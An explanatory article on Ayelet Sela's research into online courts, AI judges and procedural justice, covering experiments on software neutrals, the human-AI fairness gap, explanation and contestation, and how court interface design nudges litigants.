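# Ayelet Sela on AI judges, fair procedure and the governance of legal technology

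## Who Ayelet Sela is and what fair procedure means

Ayelet Sela is a legal scholar at Bar-Ilan University in Israel who studies how software changes the fairness of courts, mediation and arbitration. According to Bar-Ilan University's *About Dr. Ayelet Sela*, she is a senior lecturer in the law faculty, where she heads the Law, Data and AI Lab. She took her doctorate at Stanford Law School, held fellowships there in negotiation and in legal informatics, and remains a non-resident fellow of its centre on the legal profession. Her published work begins with self-represented litigants, people who go to court without a lawyer. *Streamlining Justice* (Sela, 2016) proposed an online court for them and tested how fair such a process seemed to its users. She later classified the systems then in use, ran experiments on software in the role of neutral (the third party who mediates or decides a dispute),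 and studied how the screens of an online court steer the people who use them. Bar-Ilan University's *Publications* page lists a 2025 chapter on AI in American courthouses that she wrote with David Freeman Engstrom and Natalie Knowlton.

Most of this work falls within online dispute resolution (ODR), which means negotiation, mediation, arbitration or adjudication conducted through a digital platform. ODR developed around online shopping, where a buyer and a seller may live far apart and disagree over a small sum, and courts adopted it later. Sela judges ODR by a standard that is older than the field and comes largely from psychology.

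### Procedural justice

Procedural justice is the fairness of how someone reaches a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the result. A tenant who owes the rent and rightly loses her case still has a complaint if the court never told her the hearing date.

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker made fair procedure a subject of experiments in the 1970s. They focused on control. Someone who takes a dispute to a judge gives up control of the outcome but may keep some control of the process, especially the evidence. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes the theory they built on this distinction in 1978. They argued that disputes over scientific fact aim at truth and belong with an inquisitorial tribunal, which controls the evidence itself, and that legal cases aim at a just division between the parties and belong in an adversarial trial,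 where each side presents its own case.

When Sevier tested the theory on members of the public, they classified disputes differently. They saw a "whodunit" murder case as mainly a matter of truth, and cases that depend on a comparison, such as whether a driver behaved as a reasonable person would, as mainly a matter of justice. They were also more willing to accept a tribunal whose procedure fitted the kind of dispute it was hearing. So there may be no single fair procedure for software to copy, even within one court's small claims.

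The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler shifted the explanation from control to belonging. They argued that people read their treatment by an authority as a sign of their standing in the group it represents, so a judge who listens to a litigant shows her that she counts. Their 1988 review of the research became a landmark, and MacCoun (2005) found more than 600 articles published after it.

Researchers in this tradition usually name four elements. Voice is a party's chance to tell their side and have it considered. Neutrality means that an unbiased decision-maker applies the same rules to everyone and is open about how. Respect means treating people courteously and paying attention to their rights. Trustworthiness is people's sense that the authority sincerely wants to do right by them. Tyler and Mentovich, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, place voice and neutrality under fair decision-making,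 and respect and trust under fair personal treatment.

Personal treatment seems to matter more. Tyler and Sevier (2014), in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, found that the courts' public standing depended most on whether people thought judges were trustworthy and concerned for them, and less on how fairly the courts seemed to make decisions. This is a problem for software, which can apply a rule consistently but has no concern for anyone.

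Sela (2019), in *e-Nudging Justice*, uses a slightly different list: effective participation, unbiased treatment, respect and dignity, and information and explanations about the process. It adds explanation and no longer includes trustworthiness as a separate item. This probably makes the standard easier to apply to a platform, since a designer can display an explanation on a screen but not the motives that trustworthiness depends on.

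### Why fair treatment makes losing easier

Courts became interested in fair procedure because of its practical effects. People would rather win, but they accept a loss more readily when they think officials have treated them fairly, a central finding of the Center for Court Innovation's *To Be Fair* (2017). The American Judges Association's *Procedural Fairness and Public Satisfaction* also says that judges who pay attention to fair treatment can expect more compliance with court orders and less reoffending.

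Much of the evidence comes from asking people about their experiences. Tyler (1988), in *What is Procedural Justice?*, interviewed 652 people who had recently dealt with the police or the courts, and found that their view of the procedure strongly influenced both their satisfaction and their opinion of the authorities. In interviews, though, people who are pleased with a result may judge the procedure more favourably because of it. Experiments avoid this problem by giving some participants a say and denying it to others.

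Researchers still disagree about why having a say matters so much. One answer, close to Thibaut and Walker's, is that people expect it to help them get what they want. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) support this answer in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, where they found that people who have voice in a process think they will get what they want from it. Lind and Tyler argue that people value a say for what it conveys about their standing, whatever it achieves. In 1990 Lind and two colleagues tried to separate the two motives by letting some participants speak only after the decision was final. Those participants thought the procedure was less fair than did people who spoke before the decision, but fairer than did people who had no say, which suggests that both motives matter.

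### Perceived and actual fairness

The 1990 result suggests that having a say makes a procedure feel fairer even when what people say cannot change anything. An authority could exploit this by inviting people to speak with no intention of listening. MacCoun called procedural fairness a double-edged sword for reasons like this.

Perceived procedural justice is how fair a process seems to the people who went through it, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Actual procedural justice is whether the process meets legal and moral standards such as notice, a hearing, impartiality and reasons, whatever the parties feel. For example, a tenant might type three paragraphs about a broken boiler into a court's website and see a message thanking her for telling her side. If the program behind the page uses only the rent ledger, she feels heard and would rate the process well in a satisfaction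 survey, even though nothing she wrote affected the result.

Legal theorists mostly mean actual fairness when they write about procedural justice. In *Procedural Justice*, Solum (2004) argues that applying general laws to particular cases requires procedure because courts know the facts and the law imperfectly, rules leave matters open, and people are partial to their own side. He derives two principles for judging whether a procedure is fair. The participation principle requires at least notice and an opportunity to be heard. The accuracy principle judges a procedure by how well it reaches legally correct results, with exceptions where fairness itself justifies a departure. The court website in the example fails the participation principle, and it also fails the accuracy principle if the boiler gave the tenant a defence.

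Perceptions still matter in court design. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, including Thibaut and Walker, held in *Procedure* that a democracy cannot work out which procedures are acceptable without considering how the participants see them. In *Can Computers Be Fair?*, Sela (2018) studied how disputants experience software and human neutrals, but also raised the concern, which no questionnaire can settle, that "machine made justice" might not meet proper procedural standards.

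Both kinds of fairness contribute to legitimacy. A court is legitimate when it has a rightful claim to decide and people accept its decisions as binding, including the ones they dislike. Acceptance depends largely on perception, which is why Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked whether "robot judges" might weaken people's willingness to obey the law. The rightful claim depends on the procedure itself, and Solum treats rights of participation as essential to the legitimacy of any process that binds people. A court with satisfied users but a hollow procedure may keep its authority for years, but it does not deserve that authority and could lose it once the users find out how the program works. If a court follows every rule but leaves people feeling brushed aside, they may ignore its orders.

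### Sela's classes of online process

The stakes for fairness depend on what the software does. In *The Effect of Online Technologies on Dispute Resolution System Design*, Sela (2017) sorted technology's effects on the process into transposition, restructuring and novelty. In her 2019 work on courts, she replaced novelty with a narrower class, automation. The novelty class had included models with no current use in courts, such as crowdsourced decisions by internet users.

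- **Transposed** processes move an existing exchange online and otherwise leave it alone, as when a judge hears the parties by video.
- **Restructured** processes simplify and organise the way people supply and exchange information. England's online service for money claims, for instance, takes a claimant through a series of questions and lets the two sides upload evidence and trade settlement offers. People made more than 51,000 claims on it between March 2018 and February 2019.
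- **Automated** processes use algorithms to help the parties or the neutral, or to do the neutral's work. In the Resolution Center of the marketplace eBay, software guides buyers and sellers through about 60 million disputes a year, and roughly 90 percent of them end without any eBay employee taking part.

Many online courts combine the classes. At the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims and other disputes, an automated questionnaire first helps people diagnose their problem and shows them their options. Those who file a case can negotiate with the other side by typed message, then work with a staff mediator. If that fails, a human tribunal member decides. By December 2018, people had used the questionnaire over 50,000 times and the tribunal had processed nearly 9,000 disputes.

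Sela's automated class includes both programs that help litigants find the right form and programs that decide who wins. The two have very different implications for the fairness of a court, and only the second kind is an AI judge. eBay's system also guides buyers and sellers towards settling between themselves, so its 90 percent figure doesn't mean that software ruled on some 54 million disputes.

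Harvard Law School's *Yale Law School’s Seminar in Private Law* (2016) reports Tyler's view of which disputes belong online. He thought ODR was suitable for clearing up misunderstandings and solving coordination problems, but not for deeper conflicts in a relationship, where important interests or values are at stake beyond the quarrel itself. That fits his account of fairness as a matter of standing.

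### Technology as a "fourth party"

An ordinary dispute has two parties, and the mediator or judge is a third. In the first book on online dispute resolution (ODR), published in 2001, Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin called the technology a fourth party. The University of Haifa's *Prof. Ethan Katsh* (2026) credits Katsh with co-directing the project that led to eBay's ODR system.

The metaphor means that a platform does more than carry messages, because its appearance, arrangement and functions determine what people can do on it and make some actions more likely than others. For example, a form with a 500-character limit restricts how much anyone can say about a grievance, even though no one taking part decided that it should, whereas a human mediator can ask to hear more. Sela treats the fourth party as an instance of the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that "code is law". She also treats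 it as a forerunner of her own work on choice architecture, the way a screen or form presents options and so influences what people choose.

The metaphor can mislead because a program, unlike a party to a dispute, has no interests and does not answer for its conduct. *The Third Party and Beyond* accounts for the people who commissioned, wrote and maintain the program by adding a fifth party, the provider of the technology. Katsh later returned to the subject with Wing, Martinez and colleagues in *Designing Ethical Online Dispute Resolution Systems* (2021), which examines the ethical choices involved in designing such systems and governing their use.

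### One debt claim, from web form to AI judge

In *Technologies of Mass Arbitration*, Sela (2025) identifies debt collection as one of the high-volume areas of law that technology could help reform. A small invented claim shows how far technology can help. A plumber says a customer owes $900 for a new water heater. The customer says that the heater leaked from the first day and that she paid someone else $300 to fix it.

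In the simplest version, the court gives both sides a web form, and a judge reads the answers and decides. Even though a human makes the decision, the form affects the customer's voice. If it lets her tick "I have paid" or "I do not owe this money" but leaves no space for a complaint about the work, the judge may never learn of the leak.

The court might then add software that reads the file before the judge does. It checks the invoice, identifies the leak as the point in dispute and drafts an order for $600, which the judge can sign or change. How well this protects the customer depends on human oversight, meaning a person's power and practical ability to check, correct or overrule what software decides. A judge with eighty such files to clear by lunchtime has the power to change the draft but may not have time to check it.

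Finally, the court can let the software issue the order itself, without a judge reading the file. Such a system could easily handle an unpaid invoice that nobody contests. The leak is harder, because someone must judge whether the plumber did a proper job, and Sevier's participants regarded that sort of comparison as a matter of justice more than of fact. The customer may not notice any difference, since her order could read the same whether a judge wrote it, signed it or never saw it.

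NCSC's *ODR Resolution Design Framework* (2017) predicted that courts would find this last step especially difficult because they have a strong culture of leaving decisions to humans. It noted that companies offering fully automated processes tended to keep them for simple, structured decisions, and that the approach seemed best suited to disputes that would not normally reach a formal court. Language models can now read and answer a free-text account of a leaking heater, so the technical part of that assessment is out of date, but the point about court culture does not depend on what the software can do.

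## Experiments on software neutrals, human judges and litigant voice

Courts may have people decide cases because litigants want it that way, or only because judges are used to it. Two experiments by Sela, both measuring perceived procedural justice, help to separate these explanations. In the earlier one, published in *Streamlining Justice*, the judge was always a person, and Sela varied how the judge and litigant communicated. In *Can Computers Be Fair?*, two years later, she varied whether people believed the neutral was a person or a program.

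### A judge on video and a litigant in writing

The 2016 experiment tested a model online court for self-represented litigants in dispute with a government agency, such as people appealing against the loss of a benefit. Sela compared asynchronous designs, in which one side leaves a message and the other answers later, as with email. The judge's and the litigant's messages could each be written or recorded on video.

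Whether the judge wrote or appeared on video consistently affected how litigants experienced the process, both for litigants who wrote and for those who recorded themselves on video. Litigants had the best experience of the procedure when they wrote and the judge appeared on video. This arrangement worked better than a two-way exchange of text, which was the usual design of online dispute resolution at the time, and better than a two-way exchange of video, which theorists had favoured.

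The comparison with two-way text matters most in practice, because many online litigants never see the person who decides their case. At the Traffic Penalty Tribunal in England and Wales, where motorists appeal against fines, Sela later reported that 76 percent of appeals involved only a written decision, 16 percent had a telephone hearing and 8 percent had a hearing in person. If her experimental result carries over to a tribunal like this, adjudicators could make the process feel fairer by recording a short video instead of typing, without motorists having to do anything differently.

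Two effects together could plausibly explain why people prefer to write to someone they can see. A litigant who can see the judge can look for signs of attention and respect, the personal treatment that Tyler and Sevier linked to the courts' public standing. Writing lets her check a date against her papers, delete a sentence that came out wrong and avoid performing for a camera. If so, voice would depend less on how much of the speaker a medium conveys than on whether she can say what she means and can tell that someone took it in. Other explanations also fit, including that people find it tedious to record themselves.

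The finding supports human judges less strongly than it may seem to. Every version had a human judge, so litigants may have responded either to seeing a face or to knowing that a person was handling their case. The distinction matters more now than it did in 2016, because software can produce a convincing video of a judge who does not exist. A court could add such a video to an automated ruling and perhaps get the same improvement in its fairness ratings.

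In the arrangement that litigants liked best, the judge cannot see them. Critics of online courts, whose arguments Sela set out in 2019, say that online proceedings hinder fact-finding and stop judges from assessing credibility and demeanour, which makes a correct judgment less likely. If they are right, a process could seem fairer to litigants while doing worse on Solum's accuracy principle. But if demeanour is a poor guide to honesty, the judge loses little by reading text. Asking litigants how fair the process felt cannot show which is true.

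### When the neutral is software

For her 2018 experiment, Sela moved from a court setting to an e-commerce dispute and compared human and software neutrals in both mediation and arbitration, which made four versions. A mediator helps the parties reach their own agreement, while an arbitrator decides for them. Sela also proposed a questionnaire designed for online processes to measure how fair disputants found them.

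The difference between the human and software versions was what Sela told participants about the neutral. In a later description, she calls this factor the program's "perceived agency". Varying the description lets an experimenter test whether believing that one is dealing with a machine changes how fair a process seems. Comparing a skilled human mediator with a clumsy program would mostly show that people dislike clumsy mediation. However, Sela's design shows little about how people react to the things software does badly, such as missing the point of a complaint.

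Including both mediation and arbitration makes the comparison more informative because theories of procedural justice imply different results for them. Thibaut and Walker argue that people care about control. Parties in mediation can refuse any settlement, so it should matter little whether a program proposes it. In arbitration they have given up control of the outcome, so they have more reason to worry about who decides it. Lind and Tyler argue that people care about their standing, which implies that software should be at a disadvantage in both roles, and possibly a larger one in mediation, where much of the work is listening.

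Even a strong result from e-commerce, in either direction, would not transfer directly to public courts, because people may expect different things from the two. A buyer who wants a refund for a faulty phone probably does not look to an online marketplace for confirmation that she counts as a member of society, while a defendant in an eviction case might well look to a court for it. Sela used the comparison to discuss the design, regulation and practice of online dispute resolution, and she called for an updated research agenda.

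The technology has since changed, which makes that call more pressing. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy (2026), in *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, describe research in which language models acting as mediators were rated highly, compared with humans, for their choice of intervention and the wording of their messages. Researchers can now vary the mediator itself as well as how it is described.

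*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played the seller in a purchase dispute and argued by chat with a buyer played by an AI system. Some sellers had no mediator, some had a language model as mediator, and some had a human mediator. Both kinds of mediator could watch the conversation and step in. The language model had instructions to stay neutral and guide the parties towards a voluntary agreement.

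The title's conclusion favours the software, but the human mediators were crowd workers from an online recruitment site, so the experiment does not compare a language model with an experienced professional. Only one of the two disputants was human. A seller who calms down has also not necessarily been treated fairly, since a mediator could calm him by talking him out of a good claim.

### The robot court experiments

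Chen and colleagues asked about judges. They cited Sela's 2018 article but collected their evidence in another way. In two experiments with a large American sample, participants read short descriptions of cases, known as vignettes, and rated how fair the procedure was. The descriptions varied in four respects:

- whether a human or an algorithm decided;
- whether the case concerned consumer arbitration, bail (release before trial) or a criminal sentence;
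- whether the party had a hearing;
- whether the decision was interpretable, meaning that a person could understand how the judge had reached it.

Participants rated proceedings before human judges as fairer than those before AI judges, a difference that Chen and colleagues call the human-AI fairness gap. They also found that hearings and interpretable decisions could narrow the gap. A hearing raised the ratings of AI judges as well as human ones, so participants did not regard speaking to a machine as pointless. An AI judge that offered a hearing or an interpretable decision could score as well as a human judge who offered neither.

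That last comparison should be read with care because it gives the machine a better procedure than the human. If the customer with the leaking water heater could choose between a judge who reads the file and issues a one-line order and software that questions her about the leak and explains its ruling, she might well find the software at least as fair. But a hearing also improved the ratings of human judges, so a judge who gave her the same hearing and explanation would probably keep some of the human advantage in perceived fairness.

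Chen and colleagues have a reasonable answer to this, quoting the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who argues that AI judges need only be as fair as human judges, not perfectly fair. In a court with a long backlog, a full hearing before a person may not be available. The strength of this answer depends on the court, and it gets weaker if cheap software becomes a reason not to hire the judges who could have held the hearings.

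They also looked into why the gap exists, using an exploratory mediation analysis. This statistical method, which is unrelated to mediating disputes, estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate belief. Doubts about the accuracy of the outcome and the thoroughness of the process accounted for more of the gap than doubts about whether the party had a voice or the judge understood her position. Chen and colleagues infer that good evidence of accuracy might eventually close the gap in areas where accuracy is measurable.

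This seems to count against the view that personal treatment matters most, but the difference may come from the participants' position. Someone reading about a stranger's bail hearing can easily ask whether the process looks competent, because nobody has ignored or misunderstood her. Sela's experiments concerned the experience of disputants, who have more reason to care whether the neutral understood what they were trying to say. People who dislike the idea of a robot judge may also mark it down on accuracy because that is the most respectable complaint available, and an exploratory analysis cannot rule this out.

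Vignettes let researchers ask thousands of people the same question about sentencing without assigning real defendants to an experimental robot judge, which no court would do. They are also easy to repeat in other countries. In *Would People Reject AI Judgments as Being Procedurally Unfair?*, Bentsen and Johannesson used them with a representative sample of Norwegians and added the case of software that only supports a human judge.

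The age of the American results matters more than it would for most findings in psychology, because Chen and colleagues published them in autumn 2022, just before chatbots came into wide use. If the gap depends mainly on how accurate people believe machines are, several years of using chatbots could have narrowed it, or widened it for people who have caught a chatbot inventing a court case.

### Feeling heard and being able to contest

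Even if a new experiment found no gap, an AI judge might still be unfair, because people can only judge what they can see of a process, and the most important faults in court software may be invisible to them. This limits the approach of Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, who treat the perceptions of lay people and professionals as a significant guide to whether society should want AI in dispute resolution, and as an important means of assessing its legitimacy.

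Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, put contestation, the ability to challenge what a system produced, at the centre of the problem. A litigant who does not know how software profiled her, or why it generated a particular argument, cannot say what is wrong with the result. The water heater case shows how this could happen even with a considerate human judge. Suppose the program summarising the file describes the leak as an excuse the customer raised only after the bill arrived. The judge gives her ten minutes, listens politely and signs the draft order. She leaves feeling that she had her say, without learning that the summary existed or needed correcting.

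Metikoš and van Domselaar draw on several theories of procedural justice to explain what she has lost. On a utilitarian view, contestation is valuable because it corrects errors. On one rights-based view, it is valuable because it respects people as rational agents who can answer for themselves, and on relational views, because it respects them as social beings. A questionnaire may detect part of what the relational theories describe, because people often notice disrespect, but it cannot detect an error that the litigant never hears about.

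The obvious remedy is an explanation, but some explanations give people more to contest than others. A general explanation describes how a system usually works, while a specific one deals with the case at hand. ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges that can predict the outcome of cases, gives only general explanations and cannot show how it arrived at a given prediction. The Brazilian system INACIA sorts cases by whether they have a basis in law, and its designers instructed its language model to give reasons for each case.

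A specific explanation can still be false. Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish a faithful explanation, which shows how the system actually worked, from one that is merely plausible. Suppose software rules against the customer and gives as its reason that her photographs of the leak had no date. If it actually ruled against her because plumbers with invoices usually win, she will use her appeal to prove when she took the photographs and lose again.

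This is a serious problem for attempts to close the fairness gap with better explanations. In a vignette, the experimenter can stipulate that a decision is interpretable. A real litigant sees only the text, and a fluent but unfaithful explanation would probably reassure her as much as a true one. Chen and colleagues distinguish models that are inherently interpretable from models that need a separate explanation afterward, and their case for interpretable decisions is strongest for the first kind. Courts that want inherently interpretable models may have to accept less accuracy, a trade-off that Metikoš and van Domselaar treat as partly a moral question.

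The EU's Court of Justice held in 2025 that the right to an explanation under data protection law exists mainly to enable people to contest automated decisions. That right covers only fully automated decisions, so it would apply to a robot judge but not to the program that summarised the customer's file. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act does cover software that assists judges, and entitles people to a meaningful explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither law specifies how faithful the explanation must be. Metikoš and van Domselaar suggest that a relational approach could protect litigants best, because it would focus on whether the right works in practice.

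An older objection, more basic than those about explanations, draws on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, whom Chen and colleagues discuss. Fuller held that adjudication is distinctive because it lets the affected party present proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in her favour, and that anything that makes this participation meaningless destroys the integrity of adjudication. On this view, a machine that cannot respond to reasons is not a judge, however high its ratings. Language models do change their answers when the arguments change, so the dispute is now largely about whether they do so for the right reasons.

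Sela concedes much of this. In 2019 she observed that few studies had examined how the design of online dispute resolution affects the process, and that these generally measured users' perceptions rather than their choices and actions. She gave her own experiments as examples. She was also wary of satisfaction figures. England's courts service had reported that nine out of ten users were satisfied with its online money claims service, but she pointed out that it had not published the questions it asked them. A survey by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal was fairly positive overall, but nearly a third of respondents said the process was not easy to understand or use. She also warned that making a procedure too easy to complete may undermine procedural justice.

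Sela proposed measuring litigants' behaviour as well as their experience, for instance how much relevant information they supply, which procedural options they waive and how many give up. These measures would catch problems that a questionnaire misses, but they would still miss a case like that of the tenant with the broken boiler, where the program ignores what she typed. To detect that, someone would have to change her account, keep the rest of the file the same and check whether the decision changes when it should.

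Sela has also observed real proceedings, which provides evidence beyond what people report. She used courtroom observation in a 2018 study of how judges promote settlement, with Nourit Zimerman and Michal Alberstein. In 2026 she and Hadar Dancig-Rosenberg published an observational study of remote detention hearings during the Covid pandemic. Bar-Ilan University lists it under a Hebrew title that means roughly "The right to be present through the screen". The right to be present is a legal entitlement, so the study concerns actual participation.

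Observation suits that subject because someone watching a remote hearing can note whether the detainee seems able to follow it, whether anyone invites him to speak and whether he can consult his lawyer. A detainee who has never attended an ordinary hearing might not know that any of this was missing, and so would not mention it in a questionnaire.

Detainees appeared at these hearings by video, but the court still made the decision, so the hearings are evidence about remote participation and not about AI judges. They are still a useful comparison with the 2016 experiment, in which the litigants who did best could see the judge and write their side in their own time. A detainee on a live video link may see the judge just as clearly, but he has to keep up with the hearing as it happens, possibly with his lawyer in another building.

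## How court software steers litigants, and Sela's rules for designing it

Before a judge sees a case in an online court, the litigant has made many choices on a screen, such as picking a category for her dispute, ticking boxes and perhaps giving up the chance of a hearing. In *e-Nudging Justice*, Sela argues that the screen's design influences these choices whether or not anyone intends it to, and that courts should take responsibility for that influence.

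### Why no court screen is neutral

Her argument starts from the idea of nudging, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised. A nudge is a way of presenting options that predictably changes what people do without forbidding anything or significantly altering their economic incentives. A cafeteria can nudge people by putting healthy food at eye level. Some food has to go at eye level, so every arrangement influences what people eat. In the same way, a court form has to list its options in some order.

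People without lawyers are especially easy to steer. Thaler and Sunstein thought nudges had the most effect on decisions that are difficult and rare, bring no prompt feedback and are hard to put into familiar terms. Defending a lawsuit for the first time fits this description. People also tend to decide quickly on screens and take in less of what they read. Sela cites a study in which non-lawyers processed information from legal websites less fully than lawyers did.

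The steering is also usually hidden. A litigant pressed by a judge to settle knows it has happened, but one who picks the first button on a list has no way of knowing that she might have picked another if the order had been different.

Sela argues that a court should avoid pushing litigants towards particular choices, because it owes impartiality to people whose interests differ. An online shop, by contrast, can reasonably want its customers to spend more. The designers of court software should help litigants work out what they want, understand their options and carry out whatever they decide.

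This is awkward for online courts, because their designers expect most cases to end in an agreement and design the process around that. The legal scholar David Allen Larson had earlier asked whether such programs might guide people to a settlement they did not want. Sela reports that in 2019 the head of England's courts service described growing judicial support for making mediation of smaller claims "opt out" instead of "opt in". That would make mediation the default, and people tend to stay with defaults. Mediation might serve many litigants well, but the court also benefits when fewer cases need a hearing, so it has its own interest in the design. Sela accepts that a default can be justified, and suggests telling users about it.

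Most of the evidence that layout matters comes from outside the law. In an experiment by Elena Reutskaja and colleagues, people had a short time to choose a snack from a three-by-three grid on a screen. They were 60 percent more likely to choose the snack in the middle. They found their favourite 91 percent of the time when it was in the middle, but only about 30 percent of the time when their least favourite was in the middle.

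Sela sees a possible parallel in the questionnaire at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which showed types of dispute as a grid of tiles. A plumber with an unpaid bill might click "loan and debts", near the centre, even though "buying and selling goods and services" would be more accurate. Online courts seldom rush people as the experiment did, and she presents the parallel as something to test.

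### Three possible answers to a money claim

Her most useful example is a page from the trial version of England's online service for money claims. It asked a defendant to choose one of three responses, listed one above the other. The type was clear, with the title of each response in bold black, the explanation beneath it in light grey, and the help text in light blue.

Suppose the three responses let the customer with the leaking water heater accept the plumber's claim, accept part of it or dispute all of it. Accepting part probably fits her case best, since she has the heater but paid $300 to have it repaired. But the page's design could lead her to choose another response. She might favour one because of its position, or read the bold titles and skip the grey explanations meant to help her tell the responses apart. The vertical list might also discourage her from comparing them. In a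 study of people choosing between computers, a horizontal layout led them to compare the options feature by feature more than a vertical one did.

To find out, the court could randomly assign half the defendants to the existing page and half to a version with the explanations in black. Random assignment makes the two groups' cases similar on average, so a clear difference in their answers would show that the design had an effect. The court could also reverse the order of the responses.

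Such a test would not show which version was better. If 40 percent of defendants disputed the whole claim on one page and 30 percent on the other, either figure might be closer to what they would have chosen with good advice. Sela wants choices that serve litigants' own interests, but a court cannot infer those interests from what litigants click. It could ask lawyers to review a sample of the files, without knowing which page each defendant had seen, and say which response suited the facts.

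The court would also need to run the test on the devices people use, because a horizontal layout that helps on a laptop may not fit on a phone. In a Michigan programme described by RSI, an organisation that advises courts on alternative dispute resolution, 71 percent of participants used only a smartphone.

### When an easy process is too easy

Designers of legal websites usually try to make every task quick and simple. Sela warns that litigants may then finish the process without thinking about what they are giving up, so a court might sometimes serve them better by being slightly less convenient.

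Sela acknowledges that her evidence for this is mixed. In a 2007 experiment with trick questions, 90 percent of people who read them in clear type got at least one wrong, compared with 35 percent of those who read them in small, pale type, apparently because harder reading made people think more carefully. A 2015 analysis of seventeen studies found no such benefit, although people took longer when the type was harder to read. Sela suggests that the extra time might still allow for reflection. That seems optimistic, since people can read slowly without thinking more carefully, and courts also have to serve people with poor eyesight. She also worries that pale type on the English page might make defendants skip the explanations.

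A court could also slow a defendant down without changing the font, by showing her the consequences of her answer and asking her to confirm it before she submits it. Sela cites work on online privacy by Arnout Terpstra and colleagues, who propose adding this sort of "friction" to make people reflect. Each extra step also gives a tired litigant another chance to give up, so a court that adds one needs to measure how many people leave as well as how well the others choose.

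### What Sela asks of courts

Sela makes three main proposals. Designers of online courts should meet heightened standards of professionalism, accountability and ethics, because courts have a public function and many of their users are vulnerable. They should base every choice environment they build on evidence, both when they plan it and when they evaluate it. And they should measure what litigants do as well as how they feel about the process. Besides the information litigants supply, the options they waive and how many give up, her behavioural measures include:

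- which legal information and help litigants open, and which procedural options they use;
- how long each step takes and what procedural errors they make;
- how the dispute ends, for example in a settlement, a withdrawal, a default judgment or a judgment on the merits, and what remedy follows;
- whether the litigant proposed, accepted or amended any settlement.

To measure attitudes, Sela proposes adapting the fairness questionnaire from her earlier experiments. Courts should compare the results across age, gender, education, literacy and digital skill, since a page that works well on average may not work for the people who need it most.

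Sela prefers to test designs through randomised trials in real cases. One objection is that a court would be deliberately treating similar litigants differently. Sela answers that randomisation is less troubling when experts have no strong reason to think one version is better, the risk to litigants is minimal and litigants stand to benefit from the results. Where a trial is impossible, a court can compare behaviour before and after a redesign, provided it makes one change at a time and records the date of each. As far as she knew in 2019, no online court had tested different choice architectures in its pilots. She considers this an ethical failing, because a page influences people just as much when it hasn't been tested.

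Sunstein has argued that nudges are easier to defend when they help people find their way or teach them something. His critics object that a government that nudges people fails to respect their authority to make their own choices. Sela does not settle this dispute, but she points out that even on Sunstein's view, designers have to check that a page informs people, because designers' intuitions about this are often wrong.

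Skolnik (2026) is more enthusiastic, arguing that choice architecture already affects outcomes in criminal justice in ways that scholars, lawyers and courts overlook, and that reformers should use it to make the system fairer, more efficient and more accurate. These aims can conflict, because a page that persuades more people to settle or plead guilty saves money even when that is not in their interest. Sela's behavioural measures would help to show which aims a design was serving.

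The Civil Resolution Tribunal's 2018 survey shows why a court needs more than one measure. Nearly a third of respondents had trouble with the process, and nearly a quarter said the tribunal's information had not prepared them. Yet 81 percent felt the tribunal had treated them fairly, and 75 percent would have recommended it. Some people evidently thought the process was fair even though they had struggled with it.

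Sela has since helped evaluate a working tribunal, an Israeli appeals committee that dealt with help for businesses' fixed costs during the Covid pandemic. Bar-Ilan University lists the 66-page evaluation from 2022, by Sela, Orna Rabinovich-Einy, Sivan Shahar and others. It also lists a 2025 article by Shahar, Sela and Rabinovich-Einy on Israel's online administrative tribunals, with empirical findings from a first case study. Businesses appealing over grants have real money at stake, unlike participants in an experiment. But an evaluation that doesn't randomly assign people to different versions of a process can show only how they fared, not how much the design affected the result.

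### Should each litigant see a different screen?

If people respond differently to the same page, a court could adapt the page to each of them. In 2019 Sela thought personalising the process or its outcome called for "utmost caution", because courts must treat people equally and stay neutral. She was more open to personalising a page's appearance. Tastes in web design vary with age, education, gender and nationality, and in one large study people over 40 found visually complex sites 60 percent more appealing than people under 20 did. A court might let users adjust the appearance themselves, or adjust it for them automatically.

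Her 2021 article, *Diversity by Design*, proposes that online courts automatically adapt their interfaces to a user's attributes, based on research into what different demographic groups find attractive and easy to use. The hoped-for benefits include more trust in the court, better understanding and more deliberate decisions. The article also discusses whether such personalisation is desirable and ethical, so it develops the exception she allowed in 2019 more than it reverses her position.

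The exception may be hard to keep narrow. Sela herself argued in 2019 that colours, fonts and layout affect what people choose, so two opponents who see different pages may get different nudges. Demographic averages are also a poor guide to individuals, and a 70-year-old who likes plain pages could get a crowded one because of her age. Letting people choose their own settings avoids the guesswork and the need to collect personal data, but it helps only those who find the settings.

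Personalisation also brings a court closer to manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. A court that quietly adapts its pages to help people is not exploiting them, but its methods would look much like manipulation to a litigant, who could not easily check the court's motives.

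### Where information goes in online mediation

Sela also studied the data itself, with Rachel Ringort, a lawyer, mediator and doctoral student at Bar-Ilan. *An Information Flow Model of Online Mediation* (Ringort and Sela, 2024) treats mediation as a flow of information that the parties are supposed to control. The model classifies the information a platform receives by its kind and by how it is then used. A companion article in Hebrew (2024), whose title means roughly "Privacy and autonomy in digital mediation", describes the risks in each of the four combinations of kind and use.

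| Kind of information | Used to resolve the dispute | Used for other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| What people reveal about the dispute, such as their positions, interests and feelings | Software may distort the parties' decisions, or one side may see what the other told the mediator in confidence | Confidential material may reach advertisers, suppliers or companies training AI models |
| What people reveal by using the platform, such as account details, location or the room behind them | The platform may collect more than it needs and mislead people about why | The company may combine it with what they said about the dispute to build personal profiles |

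The argument of *e-Nudging Justice* extends to some platforms that now propose a compromise or predict what a court would decide, because these can also skew the parties' decisions. A prediction is a statistical estimate, and the parties usually cannot see how the software produced it, whereas they can question a human mediator who misunderstands them. People also tend to over-trust automated answers, so a poor estimate may lead someone to accept a poor settlement.

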